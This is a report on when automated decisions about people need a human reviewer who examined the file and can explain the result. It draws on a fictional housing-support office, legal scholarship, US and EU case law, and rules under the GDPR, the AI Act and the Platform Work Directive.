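# Deciding which steps of an automated process need a person who can explain the result

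## The criterion, its terms and an example

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about people, such as whether a tenant receives help with the rent, whether a bank issues a credit card, or whether an agency treats a claimant as a fraudster. Software can do all or part of this work, so an organisation that automates must choose where in the process to involve a person. Governments often make that choice for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. It also observes that policymakers who want a person in the process rarely specify what that person should do.

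One criterion is that a step needs a person to examine the file before the output takes effect if someone affected may later need an explanation that only a human who has examined the file can give. That person should be able to explain the result.

The criterion uses the word "may" because the organisation has to choose before it knows who will ask for an explanation. Once a decision has taken effect, it is too late to have someone examine the file beforehand. The word "only" excludes steps where a written record or the software itself could supply the same explanation, though some other consideration might justify adding a person there.

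### A refused housing payment

The running example in this report is a fictional housing-support office, and every figure about it is invented. A woman applies for a payment towards her rent. Her bank statement shows an income above the office's limit because her employer fell behind on her wages and then paid her four months' worth at once. She explains this in a letter, encloses the payslips and asks the office to use its hardship clause, which allows it to pay someone above the limit if a refusal would leave them in serious difficulty. The office's software takes the income figure from the statement, compares it with the limit and sends a refusal.

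She telephones to ask why the late wages made no difference. The clerk can see the figure, the limit and the result, and he can tell her the rule, which she already knows. Nobody can answer her question, because nobody at the office has read her file. The clerk could read it while she waits and form a view of the letter, but that would be an after-the-fact justification, meaning reasons that someone composes after the decision and that may have had nothing to do with it.

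The office receives 20,000 applications a year, in three groups.

| Applications (invented figures) | Number a year |
|---|---|
| Meet every fixed rule; the office grants them in full | 14,000 |
| Fail a fixed income rule | 4,000 |
| Turn on the hardship clause or on a disputed fact | 2,000 |

A risk model, a program that estimates how likely a claim is to be false or mistaken, also flags 1,000 of the 20,000 applications for a payment stop.

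The woman's application belongs among the 2,000 because it depends on the hardship clause. The software had a figure to compare with a limit, so it handled the application as one of the 4,000. No part of the process detected that she had raised a different question in her letter.

### Steps, outputs, effects and files

A step is any part of a process that takes in information and passes on a result, such as checking an income or refusing a claim. The output is what a system produces at a step, which may be a score, a recommendation, a draft or a decision. The effect is the change in the affected person's position, such as a stopped payment or a closed account. It can follow the output by a second or by several weeks. The reviewer is the person the organisation assigns to review the output before it has an effect.

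Some outputs have no effect of their own. The income figure that the software took from the woman's bank statement affected her only because the refusal was based on it.

Regulators often work with a narrower idea of effect. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the term "automated decision-making" only for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and lack meaningful human involvement. Meaningful human involvement is the legal standard for participation that is more than a formality. The same output can have a significant effect on one person but not on another. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a summary of an earlier draft, gives the example of a frozen bank account, which may matter a great deal to one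 customer and little to another. The draft encouraged organisations that could not confidently tell the two apart to apply the legal safeguards to everyone. The housing office has the same difficulty with payment stops, because a flag does not show which tenants have savings and which will miss the rent.

The file is the evidence and submissions on one person's case. The woman's file consists of the bank statement, the payslips and the letter. A risk score or one-line summary made from those documents is not the file, so a reviewer who has looked only at the score has not examined the file as the criterion requires.

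An adverse decision is one that refuses, reduces, delays or withdraws something. A grant for less than the applicant claimed is also adverse, so it matters that the office grants the 14,000 in full. Discretion is the room a rule leaves for the decision-maker to weigh circumstances, as the hardship clause does. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) note in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* that the reasons for a discretionary decision must also include the considerations on which the authority used its discretion. A statement that an income exceeds a limit does not include any such considerations.

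An organisation can automate a step, assist a person with it, or leave it to a person. If it automates the step, the output takes effect without a person's involvement. If it assists, a person sees the output and makes the decision. If it leaves the step to a person, that person decides without a machine recommendation, although software may still fetch and order the documents. If the office had chosen to assist at the hardship step, an official would have seen a recommended refusal next to the woman's letter. If it had left the step to a person, the official would have seen the letter without a recommendation.

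Mitrou and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into full automation, systems with a human in the loop, and recommender systems whose suggestions an official need not follow. The last two fall under "assist". Their division has no separate category for decisions made without machine advice. The criterion needs one because a person who sees the recommendation first may end up explaining the recommendation instead of the file.

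### Explaining a system, explaining a decision, correcting a decision

When the woman asks why, the office could tell her how its software works. It takes incomes from bank statements, compares them with a limit and refuses any claim where the income is above the limit. This is an explanation of the system, and every applicant could receive the same one. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) compares it to explaining gravity or how to bake a cake, where one gives the rules without referring to any particular falling object or cake.

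An explanation of a decision consists of the facts and reasons that led to this result for this person. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explanations of how a system functions, which cover its general logic, purpose and foreseeable consequences, from explanations of a specific decision, which cover its rationale and the individual circumstances. It also distinguishes explanations given before a decision from those given after. Before a lender scores anyone, it can describe the types of data it uses and what the score is for. It can tell an applicant her score, which data it considered in her case and how much weight each item carried only after it has scored her.

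They allow one exception, for a simple model that the organisation discloses in full, because a person can in principle predict the reasons for its decisions in advance. The fixed income rule is about as simple as a model can be, and an applicant who knows the limit and her own income can work out the refusal herself. The woman with the late wages could not work out from any published formula how the office would treat her letter.

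Some organisations give the general account when someone has asked for the particular one. BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* ("computer says no", 2023), a press release from Berlin's data protection commissioner, announced a 300,000-euro fine against a bank for a lack of transparency about an automated credit-card refusal. The customer had a high, regular income and a good credit rating, and he asked for the reasons. According to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*, a law firm's summary of the case, the bank replied with general information about its scoring procedure and did not address his application. (GDPR is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law.) In a similar case, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), from Hamburg's commissioner, HmbBfDI, reports a 492,000-euro fine against a financial company whose software had turned down several customers despite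 their good credit standing. When they asked why, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them.

These cases support the distinction but only partly support the criterion. The authorities penalised a failure to explain, so a bank whose software accurately explained the reasons in each case might have satisfied them without any employee reading a file.

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows earlier legal writing in distinguishing between explaining a decision, which means identifying the main factors that led to it, and justifying it, which means showing why it is right and just. By that definition, the housing office has an explanation for the woman: her recorded income exceeded the limit, and the software considered nothing else. This account of the causes is true and complete, but it gives her no reason for rejecting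 her hardship request, because nobody considered the request. She needs an explanation that covers the point she raised, and there can be one only if somebody weighed that point before the refusal went out.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which works through a credit-scoring example, also argues that although many tools can uncover a system's inner workings, a human operator still has to present the findings in a form the affected person can act on. A refused borrower could not tell from a ranked list of the variables behind a score whether to send in another payslip or go to a different lender.

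Adding a reviewer also changes what must be explained. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations, advises that where a human is meaningfully involved, the affected person should learn how and why that human reached a judgement with the help of the system's output. Under the "assist" setting, explaining the software therefore accounts for only part of the decision, and the reviewer must be able to explain the rest.

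Correcting a decision means changing the result, and an organisation can do this without explaining anything. The housing office could pay the woman as a gesture of goodwill without telling her what went wrong. It could also explain the refusal fully and honestly but leave it in place. A non-binding passage in the preamble to the GDPR, which Wachter and colleagues quote, lists obtaining an explanation and challenging the decision as separate safeguards. Treating them as the same leads to what *Enslaving the Algorithm* calls the "transparency fallacy", in which information about a system's logic creates an illusion of remedy.

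The two are still connected in practice. Crootof and colleagues write that someone who has received a justification can decide whether to accept the decision or how best to contest it. If the woman learns that an official read her letter and doubted the payslips, she can ask her employer to confirm them. She would not know to do this if she were told only that her income was too high.

### Other reasons to involve a person

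Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human in an automated process might play. The justificatory role, in which the person supplies reasons for decisions, is the closest to the criterion. Others include correcting errors, keeping a system safe when it malfunctions, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. One reviewer can fill several roles at once, but different roles may require a reviewer at different steps. An organisation that plans for "human review" without specifying the role can easily assign people to the wrong steps.

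Accuracy is the most familiar reason for human review. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged those who failed to respond and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were still wrong. The audit was not designed to compare like with like, so the gap is only a rough guide to what reviewers contributed, but it is large enough to be a good argument for using review to catch wrong results. The housing office might assign reviewers to the 14,000 grants for the same reason, if the income data were unreliable and the office were paying people who did not qualify, even though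 hardly any of those people would ever ask for an explanation.

Poor accuracy can be a sufficient reason to automate less, even if nobody asks for an explanation. Mitrou and colleagues, citing a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, describe a public body that piloted an AI tool to help its staff decide housing benefit claims. It ended the project because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate incomes in advance.

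To keep the system safe, someone needs to be able to halt it. If the housing office's risk model flagged 9,000 claims in one night instead of a handful, the office would want an employee with the authority to switch it off. That employee would need to watch the daily totals, and reading individual files would distract from this.

Legal liability requires a person who can be held responsible for the outcome, but that person need not be able to explain it. An official whose name is on every refusal may meet this requirement without reading any of the letters. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase "liability sponge" for a human who takes the blame for results over which they had no real influence. Such a person would not be able to help the woman on the telephone.

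Arguments from dignity can require a person in more cases than the criterion does. On the strongest version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, whatever reasons it can produce. The housing office would then need a person for all 4,000 refusals under the income rule, including those that depend only on comparing two undisputed numbers.

Mitrou and colleagues propose a test based on how complex the decision is. They want more human control where a case involves many pieces of information, some unstructured or unknown in advance, where it is unclear which law applies, or where the authority has to balance competing rights and interests. That describes the 2,000 hardship and disputed cases fairly well, so their test and the criterion would often lead to the same step. They can give different results for the payment stops. A risk model that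 uses a few neat data fields may look simple enough to run without a person, but a tenant whose payment stops will want to know what the office believes she did.

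## Why the explanation might have to come from someone who examined the file

A tenant whose payment stops could get an explanation from a letter generated by the software, a clerk who looks up her record, or an official who read her file before the payment stopped. The criterion depends on the assumption that, for some questions, only the official's explanation is enough. Four arguments bear on that assumption, concerning knowledge, answerability, agency and reciprocity. They differ in whether they require a human decider (a person who settles the result), only a human explainer (a person who can account for a result that somebody or something else produced), or neither.

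### Knowing what counted

The argument from knowledge is that an explanation of a decision has to state the facts and reasons that led to it, and only someone who weighed the evidence knows which parts of it counted. The explanation must therefore come from someone who weighed the evidence, and weighing it requires examining the file.

A famous legal version of this argument comes from the US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the Secretary of Agriculture's cap on their fees. The statute let him set rates only after a "full hearing". According to the agencies, he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what employees of his department had told him. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but had not made the decision. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides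 must hear," and the Court held that if the agencies were right, they had not had a full hearing.

He also rejected the reply that judges could check whether the evidence supported the Secretary's findings. Courts treated those findings as conclusive because they assumed that the Secretary had studied the evidence and drawn his conclusions from it. If he had not, they had no reason to trust the findings. Similarly, a housing clerk who reads the woman's file only after she telephones cannot show that anyone considered her letter in deciding to refuse her.

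The ruling is narrower than its best-known sentence suggests. The Court was interpreting one statute, and it distinguished this kind of rate-setting, which resembles a judge's work, from ordinary administration. It allowed an examiner to take testimony and subordinates to sift and analyse it. If the official who heard the argument had made the order himself, the Court would have treated the case as only a question of delegation. The criterion is stricter than the ruling in one respect. It does not count a summary as the file, whereas the Court did not decide how much of the raw evidence the Secretary had to read.

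The US Supreme Court did not find in 1936 that the Secretary of Agriculture had ignored the evidence. It sent the case back so that the market agencies could try to prove their allegation. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), it held the order void because there had been no full hearing.

A later ruling in the same dispute, the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), limits what an affected person can demand of the decider afterwards. The Secretary had reopened the proceedings and set rates for the disputed years, and the government asked the lower court to use those rates to pay out the money it had held during the dispute. The agencies opposed this, and the court let them question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record, whom he had consulted and why he had disregarded a memorandum from one of his officials. The Supreme Court majority held that he should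 not have been asked those questions. It compared him to a judge and wrote that such an examination of a judge would be "destructive of judicial responsibility".

Together, these decisions required an official to consider the evidence before deciding, but they did not entitle the agencies to a personal account of his thinking. The agencies had to work from his written findings and the record. A dissenting opinion in the 1941 case notes that several people held the office of Secretary during the dispute. Institutions routinely explain decisions made by people who have since left. The housing office could do the same after the official who read the woman's letter retired, provided that the official had written down why she doubted the payslips. If her note said only "hardship not established", the office would no longer have her explanation. Experiments also cast doubt on how well people know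 their own reasons, which is another argument against relying on memory.

An explanation may also not have to report what went on in anyone's mind. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) argues that in administrative law an explanation has to connect the relevant facts to the law behind the decision. In the paper's example, a Danish parent asks for compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the municipality refuses because the illness is not "serious", it has to say how the child's condition falls short of the statute's requirement. The paper would hold machines to the standard that already applies to people, and argues that merely having a human in the process does not meet it.

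That objection is right where a fixed rule determines the result. Suppose one of the 4,000 applicants who fail the income rule has an undisputed income above the limit. The limit and her income fully explain the refusal, and an official who had read her whole file could add nothing. Hardship is different because the facts and the clause do not determine the result. Two officials could read the same letter, apply the same clause and reach opposite decisions without either misreading anything. An explanation of a hardship decision therefore has to include how the decider weighed the circumstances, and nobody can give that explanation if nobody weighed them.

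The argument also gives little support for having a reviewer who reads files but cannot change the results. If the risk model flags a claim and the payment stops automatically, an official who then reads the file can give her own opinion of the claim, but she cannot use the file to tell the tenant why the model flagged it. She can explain the stop from her reading only if the stop depended on what she concluded.

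### Standing by a reason

Legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1995 article *Giving Reasons* points out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If an official tells the woman that late wages count towards the months in which she earned them, that reason applies to every applicant with late wages. Anyone who gives a reason sincerely is committed to following it in similar cases, or to showing why a later case is different. According to the argument from answerability, a reason is worth having only if the affected person can hold someone to that commitment. Software can print the sentence about late wages without committing itself to anything, so a reason must come from someone who can answer for it.

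The commitment has an effect before anyone relies on it. An official who is tempted to refuse the woman because her letter is rude can hardly write that down as a reason for refusing others too. According to Olsen and colleagues, one purpose of the legal duty to give reasons is similarly to make officials test the facts more carefully against the legal requirements. This favours writing the reasons before the refusal goes out, because a clerk who composes them later, during a telephone call, can no longer use them to improve the decision.

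But the argument does not show that the person who read the file must be the one who makes the commitment. The next applicant with late wages may meet a different official, so she needs the office as a whole to stand by the first official's reason. An office can do that by publishing its policy, keeping records of earlier decisions and letting people appeal when it departs from them. Once it has adopted a policy on late wages, software may well apply it more uniformly than twenty officials would.

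A person with authority still has to adopt the policy. The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day, none of them can show a resident that they have any right to issue a penalty. He concludes that explanations must include an audit trail from each decision to the agent who made it and to whoever authorised that agent. For the housing office, such a trail would identify who approved the income limit and who put the software into use, but it would not require any of those people to have read the woman's letter.

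With a fixed rule, the office commits itself when it adopts the rule. Hardship decisions are harder because someone has to judge whether a later case is like the earlier one, and the details that matter may exist only in the file. The woman's employer paid her four months late. An official would need to have read both files, not just seen two income figures, to decide whether the same reason covers a self-employed applicant whose customers paid late and to defend that decision.

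Commitment also has a drawback, as Schauer recognised. A reason given in one case limits how the office can decide later cases that nobody has seen yet. Officials can avoid this by writing something too vague to commit them to anything, such as "having considered all the circumstances". The woman would then have a reason from a person but still not know whether to send another payslip.

### Being able to act on the answer

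A third argument is based on what people need explanations for. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, calls this informed self-advocacy, which covers putting one's interests to those who decide, planning under the rules, and getting mistakes corrected. She argues, roughly, that people cannot avoid certain powerful institutions, because these either use coercion or control goods that people can hardly do without. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves within them, which requires explanations. Because institutions can also provide explanations without too great a burden, she concludes that they have a duty to do so.

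She uses the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill jobs that involved a personality test and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Most applicants, without a lawyer for a father, would have known the score but not why an employer thought it relevant, so they would have had little idea what to object to.

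This supports a right to an explanation, but not necessarily one from a person who examined the file. Vredenburgh distinguishes three things an explanation might contain: the decider's motives, the causes of an outcome, and the considerations that justify a rule or its application. She thinks people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing the motives. Her example is the Australian government's automated system for finding overpaid welfare benefits. It assumed that a person's yearly income had arrived evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigns had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

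The housing office could do something similar for part of the woman's problem. If it stated publicly that its software counts all money in the month it reaches the account, she would see at once what had gone wrong with her wages. She could then object and point to the payslips without anyone having read her file beforehand.

Publishing the clause would leave her hardship request unanswered and tell her nothing she did not know when she wrote the letter. Vredenburgh acknowledges that rules may reveal little about individual outcomes where officials have more discretion. But she still thinks that rules can approximately explain and justify decisions, and that an institution would not have the resources to tailor every explanation to its recipient. That may be right for a bank with a detailed lending policy, but it is less convincing for a clause meant to let officials depart from the general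 rule because of someone's circumstances.

People may also need help using an explanation. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could phone a caseworker, who would tell them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates who can provide this help. Such an expert has to understand the institution and may have to open the file to find the missing signature, but does not need to have made the decision. She would allow AI systems to fill the role for some benefits, and sees a stronger case for human experts where decisions impose harms.

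Lazar argues that those who exercise power owe explanations to the people it constrains, but primarily to the wider political community that authorises it. Any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the power is legitimate and held by those who should hold it. Institutions can meet this requirement by explaining individual decisions or the system that produces them. They do not have to explain every decision, as long as they can do so if asked.

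That last point fits the word "may" in the criterion, but Lazar's requirements mostly concern the system: which rules it applies, which data its makers trained it on, and whether it treats like cases alike. He suggests that someone who receives a justified decision through an illegitimate procedure often has no valid complaint of her own, although the public does. But his conditions for legitimate power include due process, so a person facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons behind it and mount a defence. A general description of the software would not give the woman the evidence and reasons in her own case.

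Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations that advocates of the right have in mind, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. By checking its refusals, the housing office might find that the software rejects people with irregular wages far too often, and fixing the fault would help more tenants than explaining it to them one by one. Vredenburgh herself accepts that it is sometimes better to reduce the need for explanations. But an applicant could not learn from a study of outcomes what the office had made of her letter.

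### A judge who could stand in the applicant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on a different ground. They hold that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. An official who decides on housing payments could lose her job and need those payments herself, but software will never need them. If decisions that involve judgment should be left to those who could one day be subject to them, software should not make them.

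The argument has some force for the hardship clause, because an official who can imagine receiving the refusal letter herself may read the woman's account with more care. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would object even to a machine that made fewer errors, because they think the possibility of changing places is part of what makes judgment among equals acceptable.

The argument's main example is the criminal jury, which usually gives no reasons for its verdict. A person who gives no reasons can therefore meet the argument's requirement, but a machine cannot, even if it explains itself perfectly. This gives an organisation a reason to involve a person whether or not anyone will later need an explanation.

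It is also unclear how likely changing places has to be. A senior official who owns her house outright is unlikely to apply for help with rent. If a remote possibility is enough, the argument permits officials who have no idea what the applicant's life is like. If changing places has to be a serious possibility, the office would have to recruit its officials from people at risk of needing its help.

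Lazar shares the concern with equality but proposes a different remedy. People subject to power can restore some equality by authorising those who hold it, limiting them with rules, challenging their decisions and replacing them. A housing office could apply all of these controls to the managers of its software without asking anyone to change places with an applicant. When a fixed income limit settles the result, the relevant judgment is made by the people who set the limit, and they could lose their own incomes.

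### The case against a general right, and the cost of review

In the 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq finds that none of the grounds he considers justifies a general right to have a human decide. These grounds include accuracy and affected people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

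This is a strong objection to any policy that puts a person before every adverse decision. It is weaker against the criterion, which applies only to some steps, but a defender of the criterion still has to identify something that a person would contribute at the hardship step and the software would not. The woman's preference for a human being is not enough. At this office, a person can consider a letter, which the software has no means of doing. A system that could assess the letter and accurately explain its assessment would be a harder case.

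Review also takes time. Suppose an official needs half an hour, another invented figure, to read a file and write down reasons. The 2,000 hardship and disputed applications would take 1,000 hours a year. Adding the 4,000 refusals under the income rule would bring the total to 3,000 hours, and reading all 20,000 files would take 10,000. Most of those 10,000 hours would be spent on applicants who meet every rule. They would wait longer for their rent money so that an official could prepare to explain a decision they wouldn't dispute.

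Relying on officials' judgment also makes decisions less consistent. Software that applies an income limit gives the same answer to two people with the same recorded income, while two officials may disagree about very similar letters. Written reasons make such disagreements easier to find but do not prevent them.

Under Vredenburgh's test, a burden is tolerable if no one could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. Applicants who meet every rule could reasonably reject a delay that doesn't benefit them. It is harder to see how they could reasonably object to an official reading the 2,000 contested files, since any of these applicants might need the hardship clause next year.

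### Decider, explainer or neither

Only the reciprocity argument requires a human decider even when no one needs an explanation. An organisation that accepts it should involve people wherever a decision calls for judgment, even at steps the criterion would leave to the software.

The argument from knowledge requires a human decider only when the result depends on weighing circumstances and the software cannot do that weighing. Someone else can explain the result to the applicant if the decider's written reasons are good enough. Where a fixed rule applies to undisputed facts, the argument doesn't require a person to decide or to explain.

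Agency requires at most a person to explain the decision, and often a published rule is enough. Answerability requires an institution that stands by its reasons and people with the authority to adopt those reasons, but it does not by itself require a person at each decision.

The criterion therefore depends on both agency and knowledge. Agency explains why the woman should get an answer about her hardship request, but a sympathetic caseworker might satisfy it by composing a useful answer afterwards. Knowledge rules this out, because the caseworker could not report how the request was weighed if nobody had weighed it. Together, the two arguments justify placing an official at the hardship step before the refusal goes out, with the power to grant the payment and a duty to record the reasons for the decision. Any clerk who could see those reasons could then answer the woman's telephone call.

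## Checking what the law requires: a reason, a person to explain it, or a human decision

An organisation should check the law before it applies the criterion. The law may require a person at a step where the criterion would not, or it may require only an explanation, which software could write. These legal duties fall into four levels. An organisation may have to give reasons by any means it chooses, make a person available after the decision, have a person give or discuss the explanation, or have a person make the decision.

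Most of the examples here come from the European Union, where two newer laws now apply alongside the GDPR. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) protects people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Italy has passed further rules for employers in Legislative Decree 179/2026. According to a law firm's briefing in the National Law Review, the decree's articles on employment apply from 23 October 2026.

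| The organisation must | Examples | Must someone have examined the file before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons, by any means | EU institutions' duty to give reasons; GDPR Article 15(1)(h); AI Act Article 86 | No. Software can supply the reasons |
| Make a person available afterwards | GDPR Article 22(3); UK GDPR Article 22C; California's rules on automated decisions | No. The person can open the file for the first time after a complaint |
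| Have a person give or discuss the explanation | Platform Work Directive Article 11(1); Italian decree Article 41(3) | Not expressly, although the person needs to know the reasons |
| Have a person take the decision | Platform Work Directive Article 10(5); Italian decree Article 41(1) | Not expressly, and someone else can explain the decision |

The law can impose more than one of these requirements on the same decision. When a platform suspends a courier's account, a person must make the decision, the platform must write down the reasons, and the courier must have someone to discuss them with.

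### Reasons by whatever means

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. The reasons must be clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. They are the institution's reasons, and the official who drafted them does not have to defend them personally.

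The institution must also give its reasons on time. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an institution must in principle send its reasons with an adverse decision, and that it cannot correct their omission by supplying them once the case is in court. By that standard, the housing clerk who reads the woman's file during her telephone call would be too late, but the standard would allow software to write the reasons when it sends the refusal.

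The duty of national authorities to give people reasons comes mostly from national law. When these authorities apply EU law, the Court also holds them to a general principle of good administration, which includes a duty to give reasons.

The GDPR applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this did not give people a right to have a particular decision explained. In February 2025, the Court of Justice took a broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-information company, had found the customer's finances too weak.

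The Court held that the customer could require the company to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data to reach the result. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation would not. If the company considered some of this information a trade secret, it would have to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the company's interest against the customer's.

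The housing office's software could show the woman that she would have received the payment if her recorded income had been below the limit, but her hardship request would still be unanswered.

Article 86 of the AI Act also creates a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies even when an official considers the output and makes the decision herself, but she does not have to be the one who explains it.

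It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed parts of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro* ("new rules for AI and work"), a commentary on the Italian decree, Dagnino writes that the regulation postponed Article 86 to December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes a narrower change. It says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since August.

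The two readings may make little difference in practice. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An organisation could argue that no system in these areas is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A refused applicant could reply that the legislators would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. Until a court decides, an organisation would be unwise to rely on the delay, especially since the GDPR may already require it to explain the same decision.

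The Act's definitions would probably also cover some of the housing office's automated decisions but not others. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A risk model trained on past fraud cases probably meets this definition, and the Act's high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to grant or withdraw essential public benefits. A program that compares an income with a limit probably does not infer anything. A tenant whose payment stopped because of the risk model could therefore rely on Article 86, but the woman whose letter nobody read might have to rely on the GDPR alone.

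### A person to turn to afterwards

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a specific law authorises it. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

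A public body would usually rely on a law that authorises the automation. Article 22(3) does not then apply directly, but the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. The housing office would need to read that law to find out whether the woman is entitled to speak to an official.

Where Article 22(3) does apply, a person can intervene after the decision has taken effect. The provision does not require anyone to have seen the file before then, and it does not specify what the person who intervenes must read. An office might therefore see it as a less time-consuming alternative to the criterion, letting the software refuse hardship requests and having officials read only the files of people who object. Suppose the software refused all 2,000 hardship and disputed applications and 300 applicants objected (again an invented figure). At half an hour a file, officials would spend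 150 hours reading files instead of 1,000.

This has some merit, because an official who reads the woman's file after she objects and upholds the refusal can truthfully explain that decision, though not the original refusal. But by then the woman may have missed her rent, and nobody would have read the other 1,700 applicants' evidence. Some of them may have accepted the result, but others may not have known that objecting would get their letter read.

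Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR in February 2026. They give organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision taken without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Human review after the decision is now more important because more decisions can take effect before a person has been meaningfully involved.

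California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027, make human review one option among others. A business that uses the technology for a significant decision generally has to let consumers opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal the decision afterwards to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn it.

The EU has not so far changed Article 22 of the GDPR. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. The European Commission separately proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. One would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. After the Italian decree came out, Dagnino still described the EU's plans to simplify its digital laws as projects and warned that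 they could weaken the protections against automated decisions.

An organisation that relies on the contract exception should therefore expect the rules on when it can automate to become looser, if they change at all.

### A person who gives or discusses the explanation

The EU Directive on platform work distinguishes between explaining a system and explaining a decision, as the first section of this report does. Article 9, which covers the system, requires platforms to tell people in advance which automated systems they use, which main parameters those systems take into account and how much each matters. Platforms must also state the grounds on which they suspend accounts or refuse payment. Article 11 gives people a right to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, so a platform cannot avoid the duty by having a manager approve the software's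 recommendation.

The platform must also appoint a contact person with whom the worker can discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons having led to the decision". This person needs the competence, training and authority for the task.

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier for reporting deliveries that customers say never arrived. The courier has already sent the platform photographs of the parcels on the doorsteps. If a manager looked at the photographs before suspending the courier and recorded that two showed the wrong street, the contact person could tell the courier so without having seen the photographs. The courier could then check the addresses. If nobody looked at the photographs, the contact person could only repeat that the software had flagged him.

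The Directive requires the contact person to be able to discuss the reasons for the decision, but not to have made it or examined the evidence. A call-centre worker who can see only a fraud score could not discuss the reasons. A platform can meet the requirement by keeping good notes and training staff to use them. This would be much harder if the person or system that made the decision had left no notes.

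The contact person may also lack the power to change the result. Article 10 requires platforms to have staff who oversee the effects of automated decisions and have the authority to override those decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this work. Article 11 gives the contact person only the authority needed to discuss and clarify the decision. A courier who persuades the contact person that the photographs are genuine may still need to ask for a formal review.

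The platform then has two weeks from his request to send a precise and substantiated written reply. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on this reply places the duty on the platform and does not specify that a human must reconsider the case. National legislators could make that explicit, since the Directive lets them adopt rules more favourable to platform workers.

The deadlines also give platforms a practical reason to look at the evidence early. A platform must correct a decision that infringes someone's rights within two weeks of making it. If a courier complains on day 12, the platform has until day 26 to reply but only until day 14 to correct a wrongful suspension. A platform that waits for his complaint before looking at his photographs could easily miss the earlier deadline.

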